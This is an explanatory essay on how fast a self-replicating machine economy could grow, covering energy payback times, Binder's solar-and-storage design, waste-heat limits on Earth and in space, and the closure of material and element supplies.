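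The US was also not trying to make its industry grow as fast as possible. It used most of its new capacity to make weapons, and 60 per cent of national output went to other purposes in 1944. The official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II* credits much of the later success in aircraft production to plant expansion in 1940 and 1941. Once the government had enough factories, it cut back construction instead of using them to build more. In 1944 it also cut that year's munitions target from $68.6 billion to $62.1 billion, partly because it needed fewer weapons than it had expected.

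These are good reasons not to treat wartime growth rates as a ceiling, but automation would not have removed every bottleneck. Makers of heavy artillery shells were still waiting for machine tools in 1944, and makers of military telephone wire needed new factories. Engineers kept changing designs after factories had tooled up, and the Army Air Forces eventually used 28 centres to modify finished aircraft. Better planning could shorten such delays, but a factory would still have to wait for new tools and parts.

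The wartime record fits the first stage of Binder's model, in which small machine-making industries grow quickly by drawing on a much larger economy. US machine tools, for example, made up less than 1 per cent of national output in 1941. We can't infer from this record how fast the large industries could have doubled, because the US didn't need to double its steel production to fight the war.

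## How soon can an energy supply pay for its own expansion?

A growing machine system needs more and more power, and building power sources takes energy. The energy payback time is the time a power source needs to deliver the energy that went into building it. In Binder's example, a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make from raw materials and yields 10 megajoules a day, so its energy payback time is ten days.

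Suppose that a fleet of such panels delivers power P and has an energy payback time T. Adding an amount ΔP to its power then takes an amount of energy T × ΔP. If the fleet puts all its output into new panels,

T dP/dt = P

and P grows exponentially at the rate

λ = 1/T

The fleet can't sustain a growth rate λ above 1/T, where T is its energy payback time, even if materials, labour and factories are unlimited. If T is ten days, λ is at most 0.1 per day, and the fleet takes at least 0.693 × 10 = 6.9 days to double.

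### Payback times of today's power sources

The *Photovoltaics Report* (2026) from Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute, estimates that a solar power system has an energy payback time of about one year, depending on location, and a lifespan of about 20 years. Payback times have fallen partly because manufacturers use less silicon. Fraunhofer ISE reports that they used around 16 grams per watt of rated capacity in 2004 and about 2 grams in 2024. Binder compared published estimates for today's main energy sources and found that their payback times are also around a year.

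These estimates depend heavily on how the analyst counts energy. pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021) reports that the same Chinese-made rooftop system would have an energy payback time of 0.44 years in India but 1.42 years in Canada. India doesn't get three times as much sunlight as Canada, so part of the gap probably comes from the usual convention of counting a panel's output as primary energy, meaning the fuel that other power stations would have burnt to make the same electricity. The payback time therefore appears shorter on a grid that wastes a lot of fuel.

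Suppose a factory burns 900 megajoules of fuel to make a panel that delivers 300 megajoules of electricity a year. If a power station burns three megajoules of fuel for each megajoule of electricity, the panel saves 900 megajoules of fuel a year, so its payback time is one year. But a self-replicating system without fossil fuels would have to run the factory on the panel's own electricity. If a megajoule of electricity does the same work in the furnace as a megajoule of fuel, the payback time is three years. The growth of such a system depends on this second figure, which counts delivered energy. The two figures differ less if the factory already ran mostly on electricity, because the first method also counts that electricity as the fuel a power station would burn to generate it.

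The time a solar panel takes to generate as much energy as was used to make it also depends on the site. Stucki, Götz and colleagues (2024), in *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV Systems*, assume that each kilowatt of rated capacity on a European roof yields 975 kilowatt-hours a year. At the sunny site Binder considers, a kilowatt yields about 1,400, so the same panel would take 30 per cent less time.

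The solar industry changes so quickly that old factory data can make estimates too high. The International Energy Agency's solar programme (IEA PVPS, 2026) replaced its data from 2020 with figures that draw on assessments of 83 factories.

### How much energy is left over during growth?

A fleet that grows at a rate λ spends a share λT of its output on building more of itself. With a payback time of one year, little remains for other uses if the fleet grows quickly:

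| Doubling time of the fleet | Share of output spent on growth | Share left for other uses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 14% | 86% |
| 2 years | 35% | 65% |
| 1 year | 69% | 31% |
| 8.3 months | 100% | 0 |
| 6 months | 139% | None, and the fleet needs outside energy |

With the world's solar panels recently doubling every two years, making new ones would have taken about a third as much energy as the existing ones delivered. This hardly constrains manufacturers, because they can draw on the rest of the grid. Outside energy lets a small fleet grow faster than 1/T for a while, but the fleet eventually becomes too large for the outside supply to make much difference.

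Construction lags raise the share of its output that a fleet must use for growth. With an average lag of half a year, a fleet that doubles every year uses 98 per cent instead of 69 per cent.

Open Source Ecology, a project that publishes free designs for industrial machines, applies the same arithmetic in *The Energy Question Has an Easy Solution* to a "solar breeder", a solar plant that powers the making of more panels. The plant starts at 1 megawatt, has an energy payback time of half a year, and puts half its output into expansion. The 1 megawatt has to be average output, since a plant with that rated capacity would deliver much less. The growth rate is 0.5/0.5 = 1 per year, so the plant doubles every 8.3 months. It would take about 17 years to grow 18-million-fold and match today's world energy use of about 18 terawatts. Open Source Ecology expects money, materials, coordination and the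 expansion of manufacturing to limit growth more than energy does.

### Why would giving up fossil fuels slow growth?

Binder used US input-output tables to calculate a payback time for each industry in an automated economy without offices or other facilities for staff. An industry's payback time is how long it takes to make as much of its own product as it needs, directly or through its suppliers, to replace its equipment.

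| | Today's energy sources | Electricity from solar farms only |
|---|---|---|
| Payback time of electricity generation | 1 month | 1.6 years |
| Payback time of oil and gas extraction | 6 weeks | 4 days |
| Payback time of machine tool making | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Shortest doubling time of the whole economy | 7 months | 17 months |

Electricity now has a payback time of one month because building power stations uses little of it. Mines, steel mills and lorries get most of their energy from fuel. In the second column these all run on electricity, and solar farms also need more equipment than gas turbines for the same output. With a payback time of 1.6 years, the electricity supply could not double in less than 13 months, which accounts for most of the economy's 17-month doubling time.

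An economy that keeps burning fossil fuels would avoid this slowdown only for a few doublings. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, but climate damage would limit their use before supply did.

Several other sources could in principle power a much larger economy, at least for a time, but wind and hydropower cannot expand enough. Binder estimates that solar, nuclear and fossil power would all have payback times of days to weeks if engineers could build them near the limits of physics. He chose solar for a detailed design because nuclear plants are large and slow to build, and fusion remains speculative.

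### A solar supply that lasts one year

Binder asked how far engineers could shorten the energy payback time of solar power if they designed everything for fast growth and used only known physical methods. They could use less energy per kilogram of material or less material per watt.

Using less energy to make materials offers little gain. Breaking the bonds between a metal and the other elements in its ore takes a minimum amount of energy, the Gibbs free energy, that no technology can avoid. For aluminium it is 29 megajoules per kilogram. The usual figure for making aluminium is 76, but that includes the fuel burnt to generate the electricity. The best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice the minimum, and these ratios have barely changed in decades. Some materials have more room for improvement. Copper takes far more energy than its chemistry requires because a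 mine has to crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal, but this is hard to avoid. Titanium makers still use an old, wasteful process because every attempt to replace it has failed.

Binder therefore reduces the panel's mass. Most of the material in today's panels helps them survive decades outdoors, but his only has to last a year. It is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, and robots roll it out on the ground and fasten it with steel staples. The film contains two light-absorbing layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that solar researchers have studied as an alternative to silicon. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, which is enough to absorb about 99 per cent of the light it can use.

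At a sunny site, an average of 200 watts of sunlight falls on each square metre over day and night. Binder assumes an efficiency of 25 per cent and further losses of a fifth, for example to dust and heat, so a square metre delivers

200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 watts

Making a square metre of film takes 4.1 megajoules, nearly half of it for the plastic sheets. The film produces that much energy in 1.2 days.

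The panels' short life matters little while the fleet is growing, because at a doubling time of two months only one panel in 64 would be more than a year old. Each year after growth stopped, replacing a system with a ten-day energy payback time would take only about 3 per cent of its output, but robots would have to lay the whole fleet again.

### Storage and transmission

The film is only a small part of the system. Its power has to pass through cables and a converter before it can travel far, and factories that work at night need storage. Binder uses iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning rust-like compounds into metallic iron and release it by letting the iron rust again. They return only about 55 per cent of the energy they take in, compared with 85 to 90 per cent for lithium-ion batteries. However, iron ore costs almost nothing, and lithium-ion batteries need about ten times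 as much material per unit of energy stored.

| Distance to the user | Payback time without storage | Payback time with storage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 days | 4.3 days |
| 100 km | 2.7 days | 4.8 days |
| 500 km | 6.7 days | 7.2 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43.1 days | 28.4 days |

Storage lengthens the payback time at short distances but shortens it at 1,000 kilometres. Without storage, the power line must carry a large current at noon and none at night. Because losses rise with the square of the current, such a line needs about 2.5 times as much aluminium as one that carries the same energy at a steady rate.

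With storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission, the panels account for 1.8 days of the 10.4-day payback time and the batteries for 2.0. Cables, converters and the transmission line account for the other 6.6, so better solar cells would not help much. If every process ran at the thermodynamic minimum, the total would fall to 3.4 days. Binder doesn't expect the exact figures to hold, but he considers a payback time of around ten days fairly robust because the energy is spread over many materials and components.

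### Counting the factories

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow the system to double in 7.2 days if building factories took no energy. Economists and engineers can often ignore the energy used to build a factory because it is spread over decades of output. But in an economy that grows at a rate λ, the average age of equipment is only 1/λ. At 0.1 per day, the average smelter has been running for ten days and has made little metal over which to spread the energy used to build it.

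Binder measures this with a break-even time, the time a plant must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy it took to build. His aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules to build, and the aluminium it makes in a year represents 62 terajoules, so it breaks even after

365 × 2.6 / 62 ≈ 15 days

or 16 days with his unrounded figures. He had Claude estimate the lightest workable plant for each of the 36 processes in the supply chain. For each process he then multiplied the direct energy, expressed in days of the system's output, by the plant's break-even time. The products add up to 154, and the growth rate per day follows from

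λ × (10.4 + 154λ) = 1

The first number in the brackets is the payback time without factories. The second term is what the factories add, which rises with the growth rate because factories are younger on average when growth is faster. The solution is λ = 0.054 per day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Aluminium smelting accounts for almost a third of the 154, mainly because the power line needs so much aluminium.

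Processing materials also takes time, as does building and starting up the factories. Aluminium spends about a day in the smelting cell, and robots that finish a solar field at sunset have to wait until sunrise for its first power. Refining copper takes a week, but copper and nickel parts account for only about 4 per cent of the energy, so this delay has little effect. The average delay between using the energy and getting the first power is 2.4 days, which alone would lengthen the doubling time from 7.2 to 8.7 days. Claude estimated that most factories would take two to three weeks to build. The hottest would take up to five, because robots have to heat a furnace lining slowly to keep it from cracking.

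| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Panel film only | 0.8 days |
| Also cables and converters | 1.2 days |
| Also storage | 3.0 days |
| Also 1,000 km of transmission | 7.2 days |
| Also the energy to build the factories | 13 days |
| Also the time to process materials and build the factories | 16 days |

All these figures assume that the factories stand side by side. In practice, goods pass through two or three transport links between the mine and the solar field, and each link adds time in transit, in loading yards and in warehouses. Binder added the same delay to every link for four versions of the system, with or without storage and with a line of 0 or 1,000 kilometres. Even with a delay of 12 days per link, all four could double in between ten days and a month.

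### Could anyone build it?

Nobody has built such a system, and it relies on parts that manufacturers don't yet make at scale. The double-layer perovskite cells have reached 28 per cent efficiency in the laboratory, but Binder's panels would have to keep working outdoors for a year behind moisture barriers two thousandths of a millimetre thick in total. The batteries rely on an iron-based catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, well short of the 8,760 hours in a year. Using simpler catalysts instead would lower the batteries' efficiency from 55 to about 50 per cent.

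These problems affect the doubling time less than one might expect. If the panels took twice as much energy to make, the payback time would rise from 10.4 to about 12 days. If they failed after three months instead of a year, a fleet that doubles every 16 days would lose little, since only about 2 per cent of its panels would have reached that age, but failure within a month would be a serious problem.

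The factory designs are harder to judge because they come from an AI model's estimates and no engineer has tested them. Binder compared the ten most important with the corresponding US industries. Relative to the energy that passes through them, most of his plants are one to six times lighter than their US counterparts, and two are heavier. Transport is the large exception, with his delivery vehicles breaking even in 38 days and today's trucking industry in 732, partly because its lorries don't run around the clock. When he repeated the calculation with factories as heavy as today's, but without delays, the shortest doubling time rose from 13 to 32 days.

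Binder's construction times look more optimistic, since a typical factory in his plan takes about an eighth of the 168 days that Tesla needed in Shanghai. If every factory took 168 days, his method would give a doubling time of about a month, and if every factory took a full year, about seven weeks. The energy supply could therefore double several times a year with either today's construction speeds or today's heavy factories, though the two together would slow it further.

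Power companies now take far longer than that to add capacity. According to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*, new power plants typically take several years and high-voltage lines seven to ten years or more, including permits, environmental review and lawsuits. The wait for large transformers alone is two to four years. Robots could build transformers faster, but they would not speed up lawsuits. A country that wanted its power supply to double every few weeks would have to give up most of these legal procedures or build where they don't apply.

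### Energy is only one sector

Binder's 16 days is a lower limit on the doubling time of the whole economy, which may be far longer. In his calculation with today's energy sources, the slowest single industry is oil and gas extraction, which could double in four weeks if nothing else held it back. The whole economy needs seven months, because each industry must also supply equipment to all the others. Making energy free would shorten this only to five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

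Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth substantially. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips, which have long supply chains and are much harder to analyse from physical principles. His own design already has a small version of this problem. Converters today would use silicon carbide switches, but silicon carbide crystals grow too slowly for an economy that doubles in weeks, so he uses ordinary silicon, which needs a core nearly three times as heavy.

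Smaller machines might remove some of these limits. Forethought expects its doubling times of days or weeks to come from nanotechnology, machines that build things at a very small scale. Binder points out that if such machines stored energy overnight and sent it across a country, they would still need energy to build batteries and power lines, so their energy supply would also take weeks to double. If they used power only where they collected it, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

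With a doubling time of 16 days, the expansion would also soon reach other limits. Panels like Binder's on all the land on Earth would deliver about 6,000 terawatts, roughly 330 times today's energy use. Growing from today's use to that level would take a little over eight doublings, or four and a half months, and scarce elements or waste heat would probably stop the expansion sooner.

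## How much waste heat can a growing machine system release?

Nearly all the energy a machine system uses turns into heat, which the system must release. If an energy supply doubled every 16 days, as Binder calculates it could, its heat would double just as fast. A single factory can deal with this by adding cooling equipment. The Earth as a whole can lose extra heat only by getting warmer, which limits how much energy people and machines can use on the planet.

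### The least heat a copy can release

In *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013), the physicist Jeremy England calculated the least heat a replicator could release when it copies itself. Any process among molecules can in principle run backwards, but the more heat it has released, the less likely reversal is. Bacteria readily divide, for example, but two bacteria practically never turn back into one bacterium and some food. A process this hard to reverse must release at least a certain amount of heat.

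For a simple replicator in surroundings at a constant temperature T, the result is

q/kT + Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

where q is the heat released per copy and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Δs is the change in entropy, or disorder, as the ingredients become a replicator. On the right, g is the rate at which each replicator copies itself, and δ is the rate at which a new copy falls apart into exactly the ingredients it came from.

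A more durable replicator has a smaller δ, so it must release more heat to grow at the same rate. England gives the example of a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and lasts about four years. It must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and it releases about 10. DNA lasts millions of times longer, which raises the minimum to 16 kilocalories per mole. The same reaction provides less than that, so DNA could not copy itself this way in an hour.

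England estimated the chance that a whole *E. coli* cell falls apart from how long water takes to break the bonds between amino acids, about 600 years for each of the cell's 1.6 billion bonds. This gives a minimum heat release of 42 kT per bond. *E. coli* releases about 220 kT per bond, less than six times the minimum. In an earlier draft with the same title, England (2012) used a different estimate of the chance of disintegration and found a ratio of less than three.

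In *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, Kolchinsky (2024) objects that real replicators don't decay by growing in reverse. A dead bacterium does not turn back into sugar and oxygen, so δ can't be inferred from its death rate. Even if we put the actual death rate of *E. coli* into the formula, the minimum heat release for a whole bacterium is 7.6 kT, and the cell releases about 50 billion times as much.

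Kolchinsky also argues that no replicator can have fixed per-individual rates of both copying itself and reverting to its ingredients. If copies mostly fell apart into their ingredients unaided, thermodynamics would require the ingredients to form new copies mostly unaided too, and that would not be self-replication. He accepts the general relation between heat and irreversibility behind the formula, which Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, had rederived by another method. He disputes only its use to connect heat with a population's growth and death rates.

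Even if England's estimate for *E. coli* is right, it hardly constrains machines. The minimum heat per copy depends on the logarithm of the growth rate, so by his method a bacterium that divided every 2 minutes instead of every 20 would have to release only about 12 per cent more. He notes that *E. coli* might grow far faster without releasing more heat, and that the speed of its chemical reactions is a much tighter limit. His minimum is about 1 megajoule per kilogram of dry bacteria, while industry uses tens of megajoules to produce a kilogram of metal.

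### Heat per kilogram of machinery

A factory's heat depends on how much energy it uses to make each kilogram of new machinery. If a system of mass M grows at a rate λ, it adds λM kilograms per second. Each kilogram takes an amount of energy e, its embodied energy, so the power that each existing kilogram uses for growth is

p = e × λ

Suppose that e is 50 megajoules per kilogram. Binder's solar film takes about 41, and the usual figure for aluminium is 76.

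| Doubling time | Power per kilogram | Power of a 100-tonne factory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 watts | 110 kilowatts |
| 1 month | 13 watts | 1.3 megawatts |
| 16 days | 25 watts | 2.5 megawatts |
| 1 day | 400 watts | 40 megawatts |
| 20 minutes | 29 kilowatts | 2.9 gigawatts |

Growth can't release more heat than this, because the heat can only come from the energy that goes in. It may release less, because some of the energy stays in the product. Aluminium, for example, stores the 29 megajoules per kilogram that it took to separate it from oxygen, and releases them only if it burns or corrodes. By England's figures, bacteria that double every 20 minutes release about 3 kilowatts of heat per kilogram of dry mass, roughly half the total energy use that Mehta and Kondev's rule implies. Any other work the machines do adds more heat.

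A factory that starts from poor raw materials may need much more than 50 megajoules per kilogram. NASA's lunar factory would have used between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts to make 100 tonnes of machinery in a working year, or 150 to 3,600 megajoules per kilogram. At 3,600 megajoules per kilogram, a factory that doubled every year would release heat as fast, per kilogram of factory, as one in the table that doubled in less than a week.

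How fast a factory can shed heat depends on its surface. The NASA seed was to cover a disc 120 metres across, so each square metre would hold about 9 kilograms of machinery. At 50 megajoules per kilogram, doubling every year would release 10 watts per square metre, which is easy to shed. Doubling every day would release 3,500 watts per square metre, more than three times the heat of full sunlight on Earth. The Moon has no air or water to carry heat away, so the factory would have to radiate it. A surface at 27 °C radiates about 460 watts per square metre. To radiate 3,500, it would have to be at about 230 °C, which is too hot for ordinary electronics but not for furnaces.

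If the factory spreads out as a flat disc, the heat per square metre stays the same however large it gets. A factory that grows as a compact block has only four times the surface at eight times the mass, so each square metre has to release twice as much heat.

Making the machines smaller doesn't help them lose heat if they are packed together. A single bacterium loses its heat easily, but a kilogram of dry bacterial mass in 100 litres of broth releases enough heat as it doubles to warm the broth by 12 °C.

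On Earth, water can do much of the cooling. A kilogram of water that warms by 20 °C carries away 84 kilojoules, so a 100-tonne factory that doubled every day would need about 480 litres per second. A million-tonne factory growing at the same rate would need 4,800 cubic metres per second, more than the Rhine carries. Evaporating the water would reduce the flow nearly 30-fold, but the factory would use up the water.

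The system also has to copy its pumps, pipes and radiators. The faster it grows, the more of this cooling equipment it needs per kilogram of other machinery, so each further speedup adds more copying work than the last. At doubling times of a month or longer, this extra work is small. At a day or less, cooling equipment could be a large part of the design, and the heat would be easy to detect. Freitas has suggested monitoring for such heat as a sign of runaway replicators.

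### How much heat can the Earth take?

The world now uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) gives this as 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with the 2.7 watts per square metre that greenhouse gases from human activity add. *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026) puts human waste heat at 1/36 of the rate at which the planet is currently gaining heat. Waste heat is therefore unimportant for today's climate, but it would become important after five or six doublings.

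The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. After six doublings, energy use would be nearly 1,300 terawatts, or slightly more than 1 per cent of the sunlight absorbed. One per cent is 2.4 watts per square metre, almost as much as greenhouse gases now add.

To lose this extra heat, the Earth has to warm up until it radiates more. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so Balbi and Lingam calculate the warming as

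ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1]

where T₀ is the present average surface temperature, 288 kelvin, Q is the added heat per square metre and F is the absorbed sunlight, about 238 watts per square metre. With Q at 2.4, the warming is 0.7 °C.

This leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, which traps more heat. Climate scientists usually estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds a little under 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the Earth by about 3 °C. If waste heat has the same effect per watt, 2.4 watts per square metre would cause nearly 2 °C of warming. Balbi and Lingam checked their equation against climate simulations in which the continental United States and western Europe released 1.2 watts per square metre. The equation gives 0.36 °C of warming, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 °C in the simulations. Winds spread heat from such regions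 over the rest of the world, so this is a weak test of what would happen if the whole planet released that much.

The next table applies the equation to larger amounts of heat, starting from 20 terawatts.

| Eventual warming, without feedbacks | Added heat | Doublings from today | Time at 2.3 per cent a year | Time at one doubling a year | Time at one doubling every 16 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
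| 0.7 °C | 1,200 terawatts | 6 | 180 years | 6 years | 3 months |
| 6 °C | 10,000 terawatts | 9 | 270 years | 9 years | 5 months |
| 42 °C | 90,000 terawatts | 12 | 360 years | 12 years | 6 months |
| 85 °C, the boiling point of water | 220,000 terawatts | 13 | 400 years | 13 years | 7 months |

Balbi and Lingam chose 6 °C because some ecological models predict a worldwide collapse of biodiversity at that point. At around 42 °C, so much water vapour would rise into the upper atmosphere that the Earth could lose its oceans to space. They conclude that a civilisation whose energy use grows by 1 per cent a year would make its planet uninhabitable within 1,000 years of the start of that growth. They assume all the energy becomes added heat, but cutting the heat tenfold would allow only 3.3 more doublings of energy use.

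The column for 2.3 per cent a year follows Murphy's *Limits to economic growth* (2022). At this rate, energy use grows tenfold each century, and Murphy found that the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. He meant this to show that such growth has to end, not as a forecast, and he points out that the growth of energy use has already slowed. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) calls this boiling point the "Kelvin Limit" and adds that greater efficiency cannot remove it.

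Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, repeats the calculation for an economy run by artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He assumes that output grows by 35 per cent a year and that energy use grows 0.9 times as fast, or 31.5 per cent a year. The Earth would then reach the boiling point in about 30 years. His abstract gives 26 years, but only because he rounds 31.5 up to 35 in one step.

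The estimate has larger problems than the rounding. The 0.9 is a correlation, which measures how closely output and energy use move together, not how much one grows when the other does. Naudé also counts all energy as added heat, though much of it could come from sunlight. Finally, he calculates the temperature at which the Earth would eventually settle, but warming takes time. At 220,000 terawatts, heating all the seawater to boiling would take roughly 75 years even if none of the added heat escaped into space. With very fast growth, energy use could pass a dangerous level long before the temperature rose to match.

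The waste heat limit is too high to stop one company or country from overtaking the rest. In Forethought's example, a company starts with 1/400 of the world's physical capital. If energy use is proportional to capital, the company would use another 20 terawatts by the time it had as much capital as everyone else combined. This would add only 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of Earth's surface. The company could then double about six more times, to about 60 times the size of the rest of the world's economy, before its heat reached 1 per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs.

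### Why does solar power add less heat?

Fossil fuels, fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed stored, so all of it adds to the Earth's heat. Most sunlight that strikes the ground becomes heat anyway. A solar panel turns some of that sunlight into electricity, which becomes heat where it is used. The panel adds to the Earth's heat only if it reflects less sunlight than the surface it covers.

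The Earth reflects about 30 per cent of the sunlight it receives. Balbi and Lingam calculate that solar panels that reflected nothing and turned all the light into electricity would add 30 watts of heat for every 100 watts they delivered.

Real panels do worse because they absorb much more light than they convert. Binder's panels receive an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre and deliver 40 watts of electricity. If they reflect 10 per cent of the light and the desert beneath them reflected 30 per cent, they absorb 40 watts more than the desert did, so they add as much heat as they deliver electricity. A nuclear plant that converts a third of its heat into electricity would add 120 watts of heat for the same output.

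The result depends heavily on the surface the panels cover. Seawater is so dark that panels floating on it might reflect more light than the water did and slightly cool the planet. Panels could also reflect the wavelengths they cannot use. If panels like Binder's covered all land, and that land had previously reflected 30 per cent of the light, they would add about 12 watts per square metre averaged over the whole Earth, or 3.5 °C of warming before feedbacks. If they reflected as much as the land did, they would add nothing. Balbi and Lingam caution that large solar farms can warm or cool their surroundings in complicated ways, which makes such projections uncertain.

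Sunlight is also limited. Perfect panels covering the entire planet would deliver only about 170,000 terawatts, 13 doublings from today, and the equation gives 27 °C of warming in that case. Mirrors or panels in space could send down more energy, but all of it would be added heat.

### Could industry move to space?

*Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) suggests that radiators in space could release waste heat directly into their cold surroundings. To avoid heating the Earth, the factories that use the energy would also have to be in space and send down only finished goods or information.

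Space can absorb practically any amount of heat. According to *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026), the only condition is that the radiator is warmer than the microwave background, the faint radiation that fills the sky at about −270 °C. The difficulty is the size of the radiators. A flat radiator at 27 °C that faces away from the Sun and emits from both sides releases about 920 watts per square metre. Releasing 1,200 terawatts, equal to 1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, would take 1.3 million square kilometres of these radiators, about the area of Peru. At one kilogram per square metre, they would weigh 1.3 billion tonnes, far too much to launch, so the industry would have to make them from lunar or asteroid material.

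Doubling a radiator's absolute temperature, from 27 °C to 327 °C, cuts the area needed to release the same heat to a sixteenth. This works well for furnaces, but cooler equipment would need heat pumps, which use energy and produce more heat. In any case, the power supply would be larger than the radiators. Solar panels near the Earth's orbit, at 25 per cent efficiency, would have to cover about 3.5 million square kilometres to deliver 1,200 terawatts.

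## Where would the materials come from, and how pure must they be?

Radiators and solar panels that cover millions of square kilometres would take billions of tonnes of material. The supply of iron, aluminium and silicon is rarely the limit, because these are among the most common elements on Earth and the Moon. A self-replicating system is more likely to run short of something it needs in small amounts, such as a scarce element, a very pure chemical or a computer chip.

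### How much does a small gap in closure matter?

A 100-tonne seed with 96 per cent closure needs only 4 tonnes of imports for its first copy, but after 20 doublings the next one takes 4.2 million tonnes. If the supplier can send at most I tonnes a year, and imports make up a share m of each new machine, the system can add at most

I / m tonnes a year

however productive its own machines are. From then on its growth is linear. The table shows what happens to a 100-tonne seed that doubles every year, if the supplier can send up to 1,000 tonnes a year.

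| Closure | First year in which imports fall short | Mass after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 96 per cent | 9 | 326,000 tonnes |
| 99 per cent | 11 | 1.1 million tonnes |
| 99.9 per cent | 15 | 7.6 million tonnes |
| 100 per cent | Never | 105 million tonnes |

Cutting imports from 4 per cent to 1 per cent lets the system keep doubling for only two more years. Increasing deliveries also helps, but in the long run the system can grow no faster than deliveries do, so if they rise by 3 per cent a year, the system will also grow by 3 per cent a year.

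Metzger and colleagues considered a lunar industry that makes nearly everything it needs but imports its computer chips from Earth. This is much easier than making everything, because chipmaking takes heavy and complicated equipment. But when they assumed that the imports would continue indefinitely, the mass to launch from Earth grew exponentially, and they expected the chips alone to become too expensive to send within a few decades. Their plan therefore includes chip factories on the Moon. To build dust-free rooms for these factories, the third generation of machines has to make 80 tonnes of construction equipment, ten times the mass of the first set of machines sent from Earth.

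### From quartz to silicon crystals

Silicon shows why a common element can still be hard to supply. It makes up more than a quarter of the Earth's crust, mostly combined with oxygen in quartz and other minerals, but chipmakers need it almost perfectly pure. These are rough figures for current industrial practice:

| Product | How producers make it | Foreign atoms | Electricity for this step, per kilogram | Time |
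|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metallurgical silicon | Carbon strips the oxygen from quartz at about 2,000 °C | 1 in 100 | 45 megajoules | Hours |
| Solar-grade silicon | Hydrogen chloride turns metallurgical silicon into a vapour, and hydrogen turns the purified vapour back into a solid | 1 in a million or fewer | 200 megajoules | Days |
| Electronic-grade silicon | As for solar grade, with more purification and cleaner equipment | 1 in a billion or fewer | 300 megajoules or more | Days |
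| Single crystal for chips | A machine slowly pulls a crystal out of molten electronic-grade silicon | 1 in a billion or fewer, before deliberate additions | 100 megajoules or more | 1 to 3 days |

The purification works because silicon and its impurities form chlorides that boil at different temperatures. The silicon compound, trichlorosilane, boils at 32 °C, so a distillation column can separate it from the chlorides of boron, phosphorus and iron. The plant then passes the purified vapour and hydrogen over hot silicon rods, which slowly thicken as silicon deposits on them. The plant can recycle most of the hydrogen and chlorine.

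Chips need such pure silicon because chipmakers control how it conducts electricity by adding tiny amounts of other elements, a process called doping. A typical wafer is doped with tens or hundreds of boron atoms per billion silicon atoms. Metallurgical silicon can contain thousands of unwanted boron atoms per billion, which would overwhelm the effect of the added boron.

Structural metals tolerate far more impurity than electronic-grade silicon. Ordinary steel can contain about 0.04 per cent sulphur, hundreds of thousands of times the silicon's impurity level. Aluminium straight from the smelter is about 99.7 per cent pure, and foundries deliberately add several per cent of silicon to make it easier to cast. About half a per cent of lunar soil is metallic iron that a magnet can pick out. This iron contains around 5 per cent nickel, which does no harm in most steel parts.

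A machine made of poor metal can still work if it is heavier, as in the early generations of Metzger's plan, but a chip needs pure silicon to work at all. A growing system therefore has to copy the purification plant too, though purification adds only a week or two to the time it takes to turn quarried rock into silicon crystal.

### Can lunar soil supply every element?

US industry uses 84 elements. According to *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, an appendix to NASA's 1980 study, a lunar factory that extracted all of them would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself, because it would have to process enormous amounts of soil to get enough of the rarest. The NASA team therefore looked for a much shorter list of elements.

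It measured the work with the extraction ratio R, the kilograms of soil the factory must process for each kilogram of machinery. For a single element,

R = share of the machinery / (share of the soil × share recovered)

Suppose that copper makes up 1 per cent of the machinery. *Feasibility* gives the copper content of lunar soil as 14.4 parts per million and assumes that the factory recovers 93 per cent of each element, so

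R = 0.01 / (0.0000144 × 0.93) ≈ 750

For the same amount of aluminium, R would be only 0.16. Since one load of soil can supply all the elements, the element with the highest R determines how much soil the factory has to dig.

Full closure requires an R of 2,984 if the machinery uses the 84 elements found in US industry, and 45 if it uses the 18 in the team's design. Either factory reaches more than 90 per cent closure at an R of 14 or less. Nearly all the digging is for the last few per cent of the factory's mass, so the team suggested that importing those materials might be cheaper. Importing works for a few copies, but after that the supply of imports limits growth.

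The team found its 18 elements by starting with the materials for structures, solar cells, chips and magnets. It added the chemicals needed to make these, then the chemicals needed to make those chemicals, until the list stopped growing. For its detailed estimates, it assumed an R of 40, which means processing 4,000 tonnes of soil a year to make 100 tonnes of machinery. That much soil contains 400 tonnes of iron and 280 tonnes of aluminium, but very little of some other elements.

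| Element | Amount in 4,000 tonnes of soil | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Boron | 4 kg | Doping silicon |
| Chlorine | 80 kg | Purifying boron, extracting phosphorus |
| Hydrogen | 200 kg | Water, ammonia and acids |
| Carbon | 400 kg | Steel, chemical processing |
| Nitrogen | 400 kg | Ammonia, nitric acid |
| Fluorine | 400 kg | The acid that dissolves the soil |

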